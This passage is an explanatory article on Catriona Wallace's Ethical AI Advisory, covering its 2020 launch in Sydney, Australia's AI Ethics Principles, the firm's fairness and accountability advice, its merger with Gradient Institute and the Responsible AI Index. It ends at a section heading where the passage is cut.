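# Catriona Wallace's Ethical AI Advisory and its responsible AI consulting

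## What was Ethical AI Advisory, and why was it founded?

Ethical AI Advisory was a consultancy in Sydney, Australia, that advised boards and executives on the ethical use of artificial intelligence. The entrepreneur Catriona Wallace launched it in April 2020 and ran it as chief executive. In September 2020 it formed an alliance with Gradient Institute, an Australian non-profit that researches, assesses and teaches the responsible design of AI systems, and in October 2021 it became part of the institute. The firm first called its subject "ethical AI", but by the time of the merger both organisations were calling it "Responsible AI", which means designing, buying and running AI systems so that they are fair, safe, explainable and controlled by someone accountable for them.

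Most public information about the firm comes from its own announcements and those of its partners. Trade journalists covered the launch, but they mostly repeated the press release.

### Wallace before the firm

Wallace was already selling AI when she began working on AI ethics. She founded Flamingo AI, a software company listed on the Australian Securities Exchange that supplied businesses with chatbots and similar assistants built on machine learning. Advance, a network for Australians abroad, described Flamingo's customers as financial services companies that wanted to sell more online and serve their own customers better. Wallace had been Flamingo's chief executive and was an executive director by February 2020. A speaker biography on the events site BigMarker still listed her as a director after Ethical AI Advisory opened, so for a time she held roles at both companies.

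The same biography names Wallace as co-founder of Fifth Quadrant, the research firm that later developed the Responsible AI Index with her. Advance calls her its founder and describes it as a customer experience design firm. Both texts are promotional, but they agree that she had a role in founding it. Her doctorate was in organisational behaviour, with a focus on how people interact with technology, and Ethical AI Advisory's work would focus more on this than on engineering.

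### The policy setting

In 2019 Australia had considerable official interest in AI ethics but no law specifically for AI. The 2018–19 federal budget had set aside $29.9 million for AI development. In April 2019 Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, published a discussion paper on an ethics framework. According to the Australian Government's *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* (2020), the paper drew more than 140 submissions. According to CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*, respondents mostly liked the idea of principles but also asked for practical guidance on applying them and wanted the government to consider extra regulation. The Australian Human Rights Commission was running a separate project on human rights and technology at the same time.

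The government published the final list, the AI Ethics Principles, on 7 November 2019. The full text is in the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019). In plain terms the eight are:

- *Human, societal and environmental wellbeing.* AI systems should benefit people, society and the environment, and organisations should account for effects beyond their own walls.
- *Human-centred values.* AI systems should respect human rights, diversity and people's freedom to decide for themselves. Deception and unfair manipulation breach this principle.
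- *Fairness.* AI systems should be accessible to the people who deal with them and should not discriminate unfairly against people or groups.
- *Privacy protection and security.* Organisations should protect the data that an AI system uses or produces, and secure the system against attack.
- *Reliability and safety.* An AI system should do what its makers intended, and someone should keep testing that it does.
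- *Transparency and explainability.* Organisations should tell people when AI significantly affects them, and be able to say how the system reached its result.
- *Contestability.* People affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge its use or its output.
- *Accountability.* Identifiable people should answer for an AI system's outcomes, and humans should be able to oversee it.

All eight principles were voluntary. They were also somewhat softer than the draft. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted that Data61's version had asked more directly for AI systems to produce net benefits, do no harm and comply with regulation. Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, told InnovationAus that the list was a "PR move" and that its key words had no definitions. He argued that no company would ever say its work was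 bad for society, so the government needed to spell out what it wanted companies to do. The respondents who asked for practical guidance had made the same complaint more mildly. The complaint is fair, and it also meant there was a market for guidance, since a company that wanted to follow the principles still had to find out how.

### The Flamingo AI trial

The government announced a pilot alongside the principles. NAB and Commonwealth Bank (two of the country's largest banks), the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft and Wallace's company Flamingo AI signed up to test whether the principles worked in practice, according to the Australian Government's *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*. The insurer IAG later became the sixth participant. Flamingo AI had therefore signed up five months before Wallace opened the consultancy.

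It is much harder to establish what Flamingo AI learned from the trial. Two other participants, Commonwealth Bank and Telstra, described their work. Commonwealth Bank reported that it had followed the framework in designing Bill Sense, an app feature that helps customers plan for regular payments up to a year ahead (CommBank, 2021). Telstra tested the principles on two of its AI products and wrote a case study, which is listed in IBRS's *Case Studies in AI Ethics*. The government also released a set of case studies in 2021, now in the National Library's Trove archive. If Flamingo AI reported a result, it is most likely there. The later summaries by CommBank, IBRS and the think tank CEDA do not mention one.

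Some of the pooled findings are relevant to Flamingo AI, which was an AI vendor. According to CommBank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021), developers found it hard to manage the ethical effects of an AI system once they had sold it and no longer controlled its use. Companies that bought AI accepted that they could not outsource their accountability, and they relied on vendors to tell them how a model made decisions and what data had trained it. The summary does not attribute these findings to any one participant.

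### The launch

Ethical AI Advisory opened on 23 April 2020, a few weeks into Australia's first COVID-19 restrictions. In its launch release, the firm said its purpose was to help organisations develop and deploy AI "and other emerging technologies" ethically (Ethical AI Advisory, 2020). Its intended clients were boards, chief executives, executive teams and other leaders in private companies, government and the community sector. It offered them advice on designing frameworks and toolkits, as well as education, coaching and mentoring.

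The release lists four aims. The firm would help clients build AI ethics and human rights frameworks into their strategy and operations, use toolkits for the same purpose, become aware of gaps in their data "in regard to diversity and inclusion", and improve their leadership teams' knowledge of AI. The release does not describe the contents of the frameworks or toolkits. Wallace had discussed the problem of gaps in data the year before in *Ethics, diversity key as AI takes hold* (2019), an interview published by Westpac. She worried that machine learning systems can pick up the biases of the people who select their data. She wanted companies to check the data and to put a wider range of people on the teams that build the systems.

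The firm sold governance consulting, which covered who in an organisation decides about AI, what those people know and which rules they follow. None of its four aims involves inspecting an AI system's code or measuring its behaviour.

### The firm's case for itself

According to the release, the firm was needed because AI use was growing quickly and few laws or regulations guided the people who built or deployed it. Organisations so faced "considerable risks" from data, algorithms and decisions that might be biased, discriminatory or wrong. Wallace's example was the Apple Card, whose algorithm had drawn heavy criticism for giving men more credit than women.

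The first step in the firm's argument, that AI was growing, holds up reasonably well. The firm relied on a Grand View Research forecast that put the AI industry at US$38 billion, rising to US$391 billion by 2025. Such forecasts are rough, but better evidence came later. CEDA's *AI Principles to Practice* (2022) cites a finding that 34 per cent of Australian firms used AI across their operations and another 31 per cent used it in a limited part of the business.

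Australia lacked AI-specific law, as Wallace said, but companies using AI were still subject to existing laws. She had made the claim in stronger form two months earlier, when she spoke for Flamingo AI on a panel covered by the Australian Financial Review. She told the audience that there were "no explicit laws" to set out a clear path for her as a vendor or for her clients. She considered ethical guidelines an important step, but said that without legal consequences they "don't have any teeth yet". Gillezeau, in *Why Australia is falling behind on artificial intelligence*, added that privacy law and some other existing laws did apply, though much remained legally unclear. Simon Burns, a technology lawyer at Gilbert + Tobin who was on the same panel, said, for example, that nobody had settled who would be liable when a business decision led by AI went wrong. In its text on fairness, the government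 reminds organisations that AI decisions must comply with anti-discrimination law, so this law still covered a company whose algorithm discriminated against women. If anything, this strengthens the firm's case, because an organisation that can break existing laws by using AI has more reason to seek advice.

The government pilot supports the release's account of who carried the risk. Its participants agreed that buyers of AI remained accountable, that staff needed education in AI ethics, and that companies should include AI in their ordinary risk assessments. These points closely match what the firm sold. The findings are modest support because they appeared after the launch and came from a handful of companies, one of them Wallace's own, but they did not come from the firm's publicity.

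### The Gartner figure

In the release, the firm cited "Gartner (2019)" for the claim that 85 per cent of all AI projects would probably have erroneous outcomes in the next two years. The research company Gartner (2018) had already predicted, in a press release of 13 February 2018, that "through 2022" 85 per cent of AI projects would deliver erroneous outcomes because of bias in data, in algorithms or in the teams managing them. IBM's *Is your data AI-ready?* credits the same prediction to a report from January 2018.

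This was a forecast, and Gartner's press release gives no data or method behind it. The release does include survey results on other points, and these show that only 4 per cent of chief information officers had implemented AI at the time, so there were few projects from which anyone could have measured an error rate. Gartner also left "erroneous outcomes" undefined, so the phrase could cover anything from one skewed result to a system that never worked. Many writers have since misread the line as a claim that 85 per cent of AI projects fail, and Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces that misreading to this sentence.

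Ethical AI Advisory did not make that mistake, but it changed the prediction in other ways. It left out bias, the cause Gartner had named, which made the prediction relevant to ethics. It also moved the dates. Wallace had cited the figure to Westpac in July 2019 as a prediction for "the next two years", and in April 2020 the firm was still giving it two years to run. The figure is one research company's forecast that bias would be a very common problem, not a measurement of how common it turned out to be.

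### What other sources confirm

The firm described itself as "a first of its kind" consultancy. Barker (2020), in *Australia's first ethical AI advisory opens its doors*, repeated the claim in the headline, but the opening line called the firm the country's first AI advisory business of any sort, which the firm had not said. Nobody appears to have checked the claim. Gradient Institute already existed. The University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018) announced it in December 2018 as a body to promote ethical AI in business and government, founded by the university, IAG and Data61. The claim might hold for commercial consultancies aimed at boards, but Ethical AI Advisory was not the first Australian organisation set up to work on ethical AI.

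According to the release, Wallace had also "worked closely" with the industry minister, Karen Andrews, and the Human Rights Commissioner, Ed Santow, on developing frameworks and guidelines for ethical AI. *Catriona Wallace launches ethical AI consulting firm* (2020), an article on a consulting news site, repeats this as fact. Other sources partly support it. The minister's announcement names Flamingo AI as a pilot participant. Wallace told Westpac in 2019 that she spoke to government regularly, and CMO reported that at a Sydney conference that year she mentioned her part in the government's AI ethics work, but both of these are her own account.

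The closest thing to outside confirmation is the Gradient Institute's *Turbocharging ethical AI in Australia* (2020), which credits both organisations with contributing to the government's ethics framework and to the Human Rights Commission's discussion paper of December 2019. But Gradient was by then the firm's partner. Both documents predate the consultancy's launch, so the contribution was presumably Wallace's own. The framework drew more than 140 submissions, so "contributing" to it could describe a small role or a large one. Wallace's participation in the process is well supported, but the claim that she worked closely with Andrews and Santow rests on the firm's word.

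The firm operated alone for only five months. The main dates, from its launch to the merger that the Gradient Institute's *Welcome to the Ethical AI Advisory team* (2021) announced, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2020 | Wallace launches Ethical AI Advisory in Sydney |
| 23 September 2020 | The firm and Gradient Institute announce their alliance |
| 2021 | The first Responsible AI Index appears |
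| 6 October 2021 | Gradient Institute announces that the firm has joined it, with Wallace on its board and executive team |

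## What did the firm tell organisations about fairness, transparency and accountability?

When Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient Institute announced their alliance, Gradient listed the firm's services as education for boards and executives, the design of ethical AI frameworks and toolkits, coaching, and keynote speaking. The firm's client list, toolkits and course outlines are not public, so the best guide to its advice is what Wallace wrote and said while she ran it.

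### The four services

Wallace said the firm had "just designed" programmes to teach board members and executive teams what ethical and Responsible AI are and how to make unintended harm less likely. She was speaking in UNSW Business School's *The Business of AI*, an interview that the podcast The Business Of (2021) released the day before Gradient Institute announced the merger. In her experience, the more senior people were in an organisation, the less they knew about the subject. She saw danger in what engineers had told the firm: management left the ethics to them, so they had to keep bias out of datasets while hurrying to ship code.

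In this kind of consulting, a framework is a set of principles and rules that an organisation adopts for its AI, and a toolkit is the material that helps staff apply them. Wallace's frameworks probably followed the government's AI Ethics Principles closely, since she went through all eight principles when the interviewer asked her how to deal with biased AI.

Less is known about the coaching and speeches. In its launch release, Ethical AI Advisory offered coaching to develop a team's or an individual's AI capabilities, but gave no further detail. An undated outline of one of Wallace's keynotes, on the speaker bureau page *Catriona Wallace*, covers the role of big technology companies, regulation, human rights frameworks and the attributes of an "Ethical Leader".

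Telstra comes closest to being a named client. On a 2021 podcast page, *Dr Catriona Wallace on responsible AI*, Telstra wrote that Wallace had been working with it and the Australian Government on the Responsible AI Index. It did not mention the firm or say that it had bought consulting.

### Wallace's article of October 2020

*Filling the disconnect between artificial intelligence and ethics* (Wallace, 2020) is the fullest written version of the firm's advice. A consulting news site published it on 15 October 2020, three weeks after the alliance with Gradient Institute.

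Wallace's argument about fairness starts with training data. If a bank trains an algorithm on biased past lending decisions, the algorithm will learn the bias and apply it to many more people than any loan officer could. She feared that society would "hard code and scale" its existing problems in this way. In the UNSW interview, she added that women or minority groups may be missing from the data. She did not explain how an organisation should test for either problem.

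On transparency, Wallace contrasted "black box" AI, whose decisions even its creators struggle to explain, with "white box" AI, whose workings people can inspect. She wrote that most AI was black box and told the UNSW podcast that organisations should be building white box AI. The distinction is useful for a board that has never thought about transparency, but it does not help an organisation much in choosing a system to buy, because Wallace did not say how much explanation is enough or what to do when a black box system is more accurate.

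She argued that companies should settle these questions before they deploy a system, since mistakes are expensive to fix later. She told them to examine the training data and the rules that the AI follows, and to hold it to the ethical standards they would expect of a person doing the same task. Managers already understand that standard. The advice to examine the rules is harder to follow because, by her own account, nobody can easily read the rules of most AI systems. A company with such a system would have to test the system's decisions instead, which the article does not discuss.

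Wallace also expected ethical AI to become a condition of winning contracts or investment. She sold ethics advice, so she stood to benefit if this happened, and she sat on the board of Boab AI, a venture capital fund. Two examples give her prediction some support. According to iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use*, Telstra now asks suppliers what data they trained a system on and whether they regularly assess it for bias. CSIRO has helped to write a framework that share investors can use to assess how companies handle AI. Neither example shows how common such demands have become.

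The article ends with accountability. Wallace wrote that final responsibility for an AI system's decisions stays with its human controllers until the system no longer needs them, "estimated to be around the year 2040". She gave no source for the estimate. The time limit also fits badly with the government's accountability principle, which has no end date. A company that lets a system run unsupervised has still chosen to do so, and it is hard to see why better technology would end the company's responsibility.

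"Human controllers" could mean the board, the manager who bought the system, the engineers or the vendor. Wallace was more specific in the UNSW interview a year later, saying that both the organisation using the AI and the vendor should answer for harm, probably with some reparation. She also said that contestability, transparency and accountability were the principles that made her clients' chief operating officers nervous.

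The article names three cases in which algorithms went wrong but gives little detail about what happened. These cases support some parts of Wallace's advice much better than others.

### The Apple Card

Wallace used the Apple Card case in the firm's launch release, and in October 2020 she listed it among examples of "unethical AI". Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the card in August 2019, and Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap.

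New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It looked for disparate treatment, which means deliberately using a characteristic such as sex in a lending decision, and disparate impact, which means applying a rule that looks neutral but produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. Using a regression analysis of data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, the department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no unlawful discrimination of either kind. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

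This means the Apple Card cannot be used as evidence that an algorithm discriminated unlawfully against women. But the analysis does not settle Wallace's worry about historical data. It compared people with equivalent credit records, so it could not show whether past discrimination had made some of those records worse. The department raised this problem itself, and warned that lenders who build and test models on old lending data can carry old biases forward.

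Wallace kept using the example after the regulator's report. In the UNSW interview, published more than six months later, she said the AI had given Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak ten times his wife's credit limit because the machines had learned that women were a higher credit risk. She did not mention the investigation. The firm advised boards to check their facts about AI, so it should have corrected this.

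The case supports her much better on transparency and contestability. The customer service agent could not explain the decision to the entrepreneur, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. Goldman Sachs dropped the wait within days of the complaints. When the regulator asked, however, the bank was able to explain its decision on each complainant, citing factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. The entrepreneur had called the algorithm a "black box", but the bank had reasons that it did not give its customers. Better-informed service staff and a quick review would have helped more than white box software, which would not have solved that problem. Wallace came close to this view in 2021 when she said that companies need a "contestability path" for customers.

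Michigan Public (2024) reported that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had later found violations of two consumer finance laws involving the card. According to the CFPB's order (2024), Apple first received customers' disputes about transactions and was supposed to send them to Goldman Sachs to investigate. This failure of accountability was in customer service and had nothing to do with the credit algorithm, but it shows why a company should decide who handles complaints when two firms run one product.

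### The Optum health algorithm

Wallace's second example was what she called "Optum's racist medical algorithms". Optum is a US health company. The research behind the controversy is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*. Its abstract describes a widely used commercial product that affected millions of patients, but does not name the vendor.

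Health systems used the algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. It gave each patient a risk score based on the predicted cost of their care, which served as a stand-in for how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick White patients. The algorithm correctly predicted lower costs for Black patients, so it gave them lower scores. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

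Of the three cases, this one most strongly supports the fairness principle. It also fits Wallace's argument about historical data, since past inequality in access to care led to inequality in who received extra help. But a hospital that followed her advice to check the training data could easily have missed the fault. The spending records could be accurate and include every patient, and cost looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. The fault was in the choice of what to predict. To catch it, a hospital would have had to ask whether cost was what it really cared about, and then compare how sick Black and White patients with the same score were, but Wallace's article suggests neither step.

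### The UK exam grades of 2020

The third case had occurred two months before Wallace wrote about it. She described an "AI algorithm" that used factors such as previous results and teachers' opinions to produce grades that "differed widely from what anyone expected".

*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, describes what the system did. After the government cancelled the summer exams because of COVID-19, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous, and using them unchanged would have raised the share of A level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to predict the spread of grades at each school, based on the school's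 past results in the subject and on how the 2020 students had performed in earlier exams. The rankings helped to decide whose grades to change. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years, the model relied more on the teachers' grades.

Ofqual reported that 96.4 per cent of final grades matched the teacher's grade or were within one grade of it. Wallace's "differed widely" is therefore too strong for most students, although one grade can matter a great deal to someone who needs it for a university place. Ofqual also found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against demographic groups. People objected to a different kind of unfairness, in which a very able student at a school with weak past results could receive a lower grade because of how earlier students had done.

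Ofqual knew about this risk. A week before the A level results, it said in *Fairness in awarding* (2020) that schools and colleges should review their results in such cases and appeal if appropriate. Students could not appeal only because they disagreed with their teachers' judgement, according to Ofqual's *Background information for appeals for GCSE, AS/A level and Project qualifications*, but they could complain to the exam board if they had evidence of bias or carelessness at the school. Schools also had narrow grounds for appeal. One ground covered schools that had expected a very different pattern of results from previous years, but *A-Levels 2020* (2020), an article from the higher education think tank HEPI, warned that most schools might find this too difficult to meet. In the end, every student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, as Ofqual's *Appeals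 for GCSE, AS and A level* records.

Wallace used the case to show that AI tools do not always give accurate results. It is better evidence for contestability, because students had to depend on their schools to challenge their grades. It also weakens her argument for white box systems as a remedy, because the grades were withdrawn even though anyone could read how the model worked. Ofqual had chosen the model partly because it was easy to explain to schools, and it published a 319-page account of the method, which FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020* (2020) lists.

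### From principles to procedure

Wallace's most concrete instructions while she ran the firm were three questions for managers, which she set out in the UNSW interview. Does the organisation have an AI strategy? Has it built a Responsible AI framework around that strategy? Have the people running its AI had training in ethics? These questions are useful because a manager with no technical background can ask them immediately. But a hospital could answer yes to all three and still buy an algorithm that wrongly uses the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they are.

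Wallace's later book, *Checkmate Humanity*, goes further, but she was writing it when the firm joined Gradient Institute, so it is not evidence of what the firm's clients received. The book, written with Kirshner and colleagues, offers a taxonomy of AI harms, a model of how organisations develop and deploy AI, and a chapter on reducing the risks of automated decisions. The summary of that chapter closely matches a Gradient Institute report that two of the book's contributors had helped to write, so the method is probably similar. The report, *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), advises organisations to ask first whether they should use AI for a task at all, and supplies questionnaires on suitability and possible harms. It then describes two kinds of gap to look for. A control gap can arise, for example, when managers give the system too imprecise a goal,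 because AI lacks the common sense to work out what they meant. The health algorithm had this problem, since its goal was to predict cost when the hospitals wanted to know about illness. A monitoring gap arises when auditors cannot read the rules that the machine has generated or ask it why it made a decision.

Other advisers also saw a shortage of practical instruction. Stela Solar, then director of the government's National AI Centre, which promotes AI adoption, said in UNSW Business School's *Ethical AI* that the gap was "in the how". She recommended checklists like those that have reduced errors in medicine. According to Gradient Institute's *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), the government has since published templates for putting the principles into practice, which the institute developed with the centre.

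## How did the firm work with Gradient Institute?

Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient Institute were partners for a year before they merged. The firm worked with boards and executives, while Gradient worked on the AI systems. Both organisations publicised the partnership, but apart from the Responsible AI Index they published little about what they did together.

### Who founded Gradient Institute

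IAG, Data61 and the University of Sydney founded the institute, which started work in 2019. According to iTnews' *IAG teams up with Data61, USyd over AI ethics institute*, Bill Simpson-Young left his job as Data61's director of engineering and design to become the institute's chief executive. Tiberio Caetano, who had co-founded the IAG subsidiary Ambiata, became chief scientist. The institute planned to do research, train people, argue for better policy and release open-source tools that businesses and governments could adapt. Simpson-Young shared Wallace's worry about biased historical data.

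IAG told iTnews that the institute was independent, that IAG used AI to calculate customers' premiums, and that it hoped to be an early adopter of the institute's findings. Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* states that IAG has given the institute significant grants since its founding, and lists IAG among the companies it advises. Gradient has no shareholders and sells no AI products, so it has less reason than a vendor to play down problems. But it advises IAG, one of its main funders, on IAG's use of AI.

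### The alliance and the joint courses

Under the alliance of 23 September 2020, Gradient offered to evaluate, design and measure AI systems against ethical goals. Ethical AI Advisory offered governance advice, organisational design and executive education. Wallace called the combination "the ideal end to end service".

The two organisations' roles overlapped. In the same release, Gradient Institute said it also trained people responsible for the managerial and policy side of automated decisions, so both were teaching managers. The release lists no joint clients or financial terms.

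The two organisations ran courses together. Gradient Institute mentioned "joint training courses" when it announced the merger, but gave no titles, dates or participant numbers. Its later catalogue, *Training*, shows what a combined programme can look like. Developers take a one-day technical course on defining and measuring a system's objectives, fairness and explainability. Senior staff take a three-hour governance course, and a one-hour version for company boards covers how AI affects their duties. The board version resembles what Wallace was selling, but the catalogue does not give its origin.

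### A lending example

A numerical example illustrates the case for combining technical and governance work. Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply to a bank for loans, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. A bank with a perfect predictor would approve exactly those people. It would make no errors, yet it would approve 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other.

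If the bank wants equal approval rates, it can approve 50 people in each group. It then refuses 10 people in group A who would have repaid and accepts 10 in group B who will default. It could also approve 40 or 60 in each group. The table compares the options using payoffs from Gradient Institute's *Fairness Demo*, an online exercise in which a lender makes $2,800 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default.

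| Approved in A / B | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 0 | 0 | $280,000 |
| 50 / 50 | 10 in A | 10 in B | $162,000 |
| 40 / 40 | 20 in A | 0 | $224,000 |
| 60 / 60 | 0 | 20 in B | $100,000 |

If the board told its engineers only to equalise approval rates as cheaply as possible, they would approve 40 people in each group. That would refuse 20 good borrowers in group A without giving group B any extra loans. A board that wanted equal rates in order to help group B would probably be unhappy with this. Approving 60 people in each group would give group B 20 more loans, but all of them would go to people who cannot repay, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank.

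Engineers can work out the disadvantages of each option and who would bear them, but not which option is right, because that depends on what the bank owes each group of applicants. The people responsible for the bank's lending have to make that decision, and they need the engineers' measurements to make it well.

Gradient's exercise uses a different case, in which two groups are equally able to repay but the data does not reliably separate good borrowers from bad ones. With a single cut-off score, good borrowers in the disadvantaged group are less likely to get loans. The user can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but then the default rates among approved borrowers differ, and no useful setting equalises both measures. According to the exercise, there is no "right answer", and a data scientist should not settle the matter without telling anyone.

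Better data would help in Gradient's case, where a perfect predictor would treat the two groups alike, but it would not help the bank in the table, whose predictor is already perfect.

### The Human Rights Commission's paper on algorithmic bias

Two months after the alliance began, the Australian Human Rights Commission published a paper on bias in automated decisions. In *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2020) imagined an electricity retailer that uses AI to predict which customers will be profitable and offers its competitive contracts only to them. Gradient led the technical work on the paper. It ran the simulations and wrote the technical content, according to Gradient Institute's own account of the project, *Australian Human Rights Commission*.

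The simulations used invented customer records, usually 10,000 of them, so that the researchers could introduce one kind of bias at a time. They trained a simple statistical model on the records and checked its decisions against three measures of fairness:

- *Selection parity.* The system selects the same share of each group.
- *Equal opportunity.* Among the people who are suitable, the system selects the same share of each group.
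- *Precision parity.* Among the people whom the system selects, the same share of each group turns out to be suitable.

The perfect predictor in the lending example meets the last two measures but fails selection parity. Approving 50 people in each group achieves selection parity but fails the other two measures. The bank then approves 83 per cent of good borrowers in group A and all of them in group B. Among approved borrowers, 20 per cent in group B default and none in group A do.

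The paper's first scenario produced the same kind of conflict with an imperfect model. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples have lower average incomes than other Australians, and in the simulation lower income made a customer less profitable. The data was accurate and the model had no design fault, but it selected Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander applicants 25 per cent less often than others. When the researchers lowered the threshold for these applicants, the gap shrank to 2 per cent, but precision got worse. The selected Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander customers had been profitable 8 per cent less often than other selected customers, and were now profitable 23 per cent less often. Lattimore and colleagues thought the company would probably have to cancel some debts and absorb the cost.

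Leaving the system alone was also risky, because its original decisions might have breached the Racial Discrimination Act. The retailer's managers would have had to make a governance decision in response to the statistical result, weighing the legal risk against the financial one.

Another scenario is closer to the problem Wallace usually described. The researchers trained the model on records from a time when women appeared less profitable than they are now. The model selected suitable women 13 per cent less often than suitable men. Deleting the customer's sex from the data reduced the gap only to 8 per cent, because the model began using browsing history as a substitute. Training it on current data removed the gap.

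In this case Lattimore and colleagues found a fault that engineers could repair. The repair also helped the company, which had been turning away profitable customers. Wallace's advice to examine the training data suits this kind of fault, but not the income scenario, where the data accurately reflected inequality in society.

The paper is good evidence of what Gradient could do, but not of joint work with Ethical AI Advisory. Neither the firm nor Wallace appears among its authors, partners or acknowledgements. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's media release for the paper, *New tools for fairer AI* (2020), Simpson-Young said that responsible use has to start while a system is still being developed. Wallace had told companies much the same a month earlier.

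### The merger

On 6 October 2021, Gradient Institute announced that Ethical AI Advisory had joined it. Gradient said that a year of working together had shown they were a good fit, and that it could now serve everyone from front-line data scientists to boards of directors. Wallace joined Gradient's board and its executive team as Chief Relationship Officer. Gradient also welcomed the firm's "team" but named nobody else from it, so it is unclear how many people moved.

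Gradient has not published the date on which Wallace's roles ended. A biography on the website of the Responsible Metaverse Alliance, which she founded later, calls her a Gradient director. The biography is undated but mentions that her book came out in August 2022, so it was written or updated after that. An undated SXSW Sydney speaker biography, *Catriona Wallace*, also calls her a director. By May 2026 she was no longer on Gradient Institute's *Our Team* page, which lists staff, board members, outside experts and even a former chief technology officer. If the biographies were accurate when written, she left the board between August 2022 and May 2026. They do not mention her executive role, which may have ended earlier.

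### The 2023 guide

Gradient kept working on how to put the government's AI Ethics Principles into practice, the problem that had given Wallace's firm its market. *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (Reid, O'Callaghan and Lu, 2023), a guide Gradient prepared for the National AI Centre, sets out 26 practices for the eight principles. For each practice, it explains what to do, who should do it and when, and which existing tools can help.

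The guide divides responsibility among three groups. Senior directors set policy and incentives. A system owner, who need not be technical, decides what a particular AI system is for and whether it is fit for use. The development team builds it. When two goals conflict, the developers must identify the conflict and explain it to the owner, who decides which goal matters more. The guide calls this an ethical judgement, not a technical one. It specifies who is accountable much more exactly than Wallace did in 2020, when she referred to "human controllers".

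The guide also describes ways to make the decision, one of which is to pursue a main goal, such as profit, while keeping the others within set limits. A bank in the lending example might maximise profit while allowing a gap of no more than 10 percentage points between the groups' approval rates. It would approve 50 people in group A and 40 in group B, narrowing the gap only by refusing good borrowers in group A. Reid and colleagues warn that such limits are a safeguard but do not push a system to be as fair as it could be.

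Another way is to assign a value to each goal and add up the values, but few people can say what a unit of fairness is worth. The guide suggests that owners often find it easier to compare the available options side by side and pick one, although the order of the options can sway them. Gradient had built a prototype tool for this, the AI Impact Control Panel, with support from the Minderoo Foundation.

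All three authors worked at Gradient. They do not mention Wallace in the acknowledgements, but they thank Fifth Quadrant, the research firm she co-founded, for discussions and for help designing the guide's summary graphics. This shows a continuing link with the Index but does not make the guide a product of Ethical AI Advisory.

### The Guidance for AI Adoption

In 2024 the government launched the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which gave organisations ten "guardrails" for using AI. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed these into six practices and extended the advice to developers as well as organisations that use AI. The department responsible for industry published it on 21 October 2025. The National AI Centre lists the six practices as follows:

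1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The list combines both sides of the old alliance. Accountability and human control were Wallace's subjects, while measurement and testing were Gradient's.

According to Gradient Institute's impact report, the centre engaged it in July 2025 to help develop the six practices, along with an AI policy template, a questionnaire for screening proposed uses of AI and a register for recording them. Gradient Institute says it worked on *Foundations*, the shorter of the two versions of the guidance. In 2026 it added a one-page summary, which appears in its *Education & Resources*.

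The report also says that the government's business website has adopted the guidance as its official advice on AI, and that many organisations use the templates. It counts more than 27,000 "interactions" with Gradient's guidance materials in 2025. That figure could include people who opened a page and left, so it is weak evidence of how many organisations changed their practices.

The 2025 guidance does not appear to be a later form of the firm's toolkits, although Ethical AI Advisory had brought Gradient its experience with governance and frameworks. Gradient Institute traces some of the templates to a programme for Australian charities and other non-profits, which Google's philanthropic arm funded and in which three organisations tried out early versions. Wallace may have influenced how her colleagues thought about boards and executives while she worked with them, but neither Gradient nor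 the National AI Centre credits her or her firm with any part of the guidance.

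## What did the Responsible AI Index measure, and what did it find?

The Responsible AI Index is a survey that scores Australian organisations out of 100 on how responsibly they design and use AI. Wallace had the idea and developed it with Fifth Quadrant, a research firm she had co-founded. Ethical AI Advisory and Gradient Institute launched the first edition in 2021, and three more have followed. For each edition, just over 400 AI decision-makers at organisations with at least 20 employees answered an online questionnaire.

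| Edition | Organisations | Mean score | Share in top level | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 416 | 62 | 8% (80 or more) | Self-ratings and 13 actions |
| 2022 | 439 | 62 | 3% (80 or more) | Self-ratings and 13 actions |
| 2024 | 413 | 44 | 8% (70 or more) | 38 practices |
| 2025 | 418 | 43 | 12% (70 or more) | 45 practices |

Fifth Quadrant ran the 2022 survey late that year and published the results in 2023, so some documents call it the 2023 edition. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by June 2026, when the Index's web page, Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), still presented the 2025 report as the latest.

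### The first design

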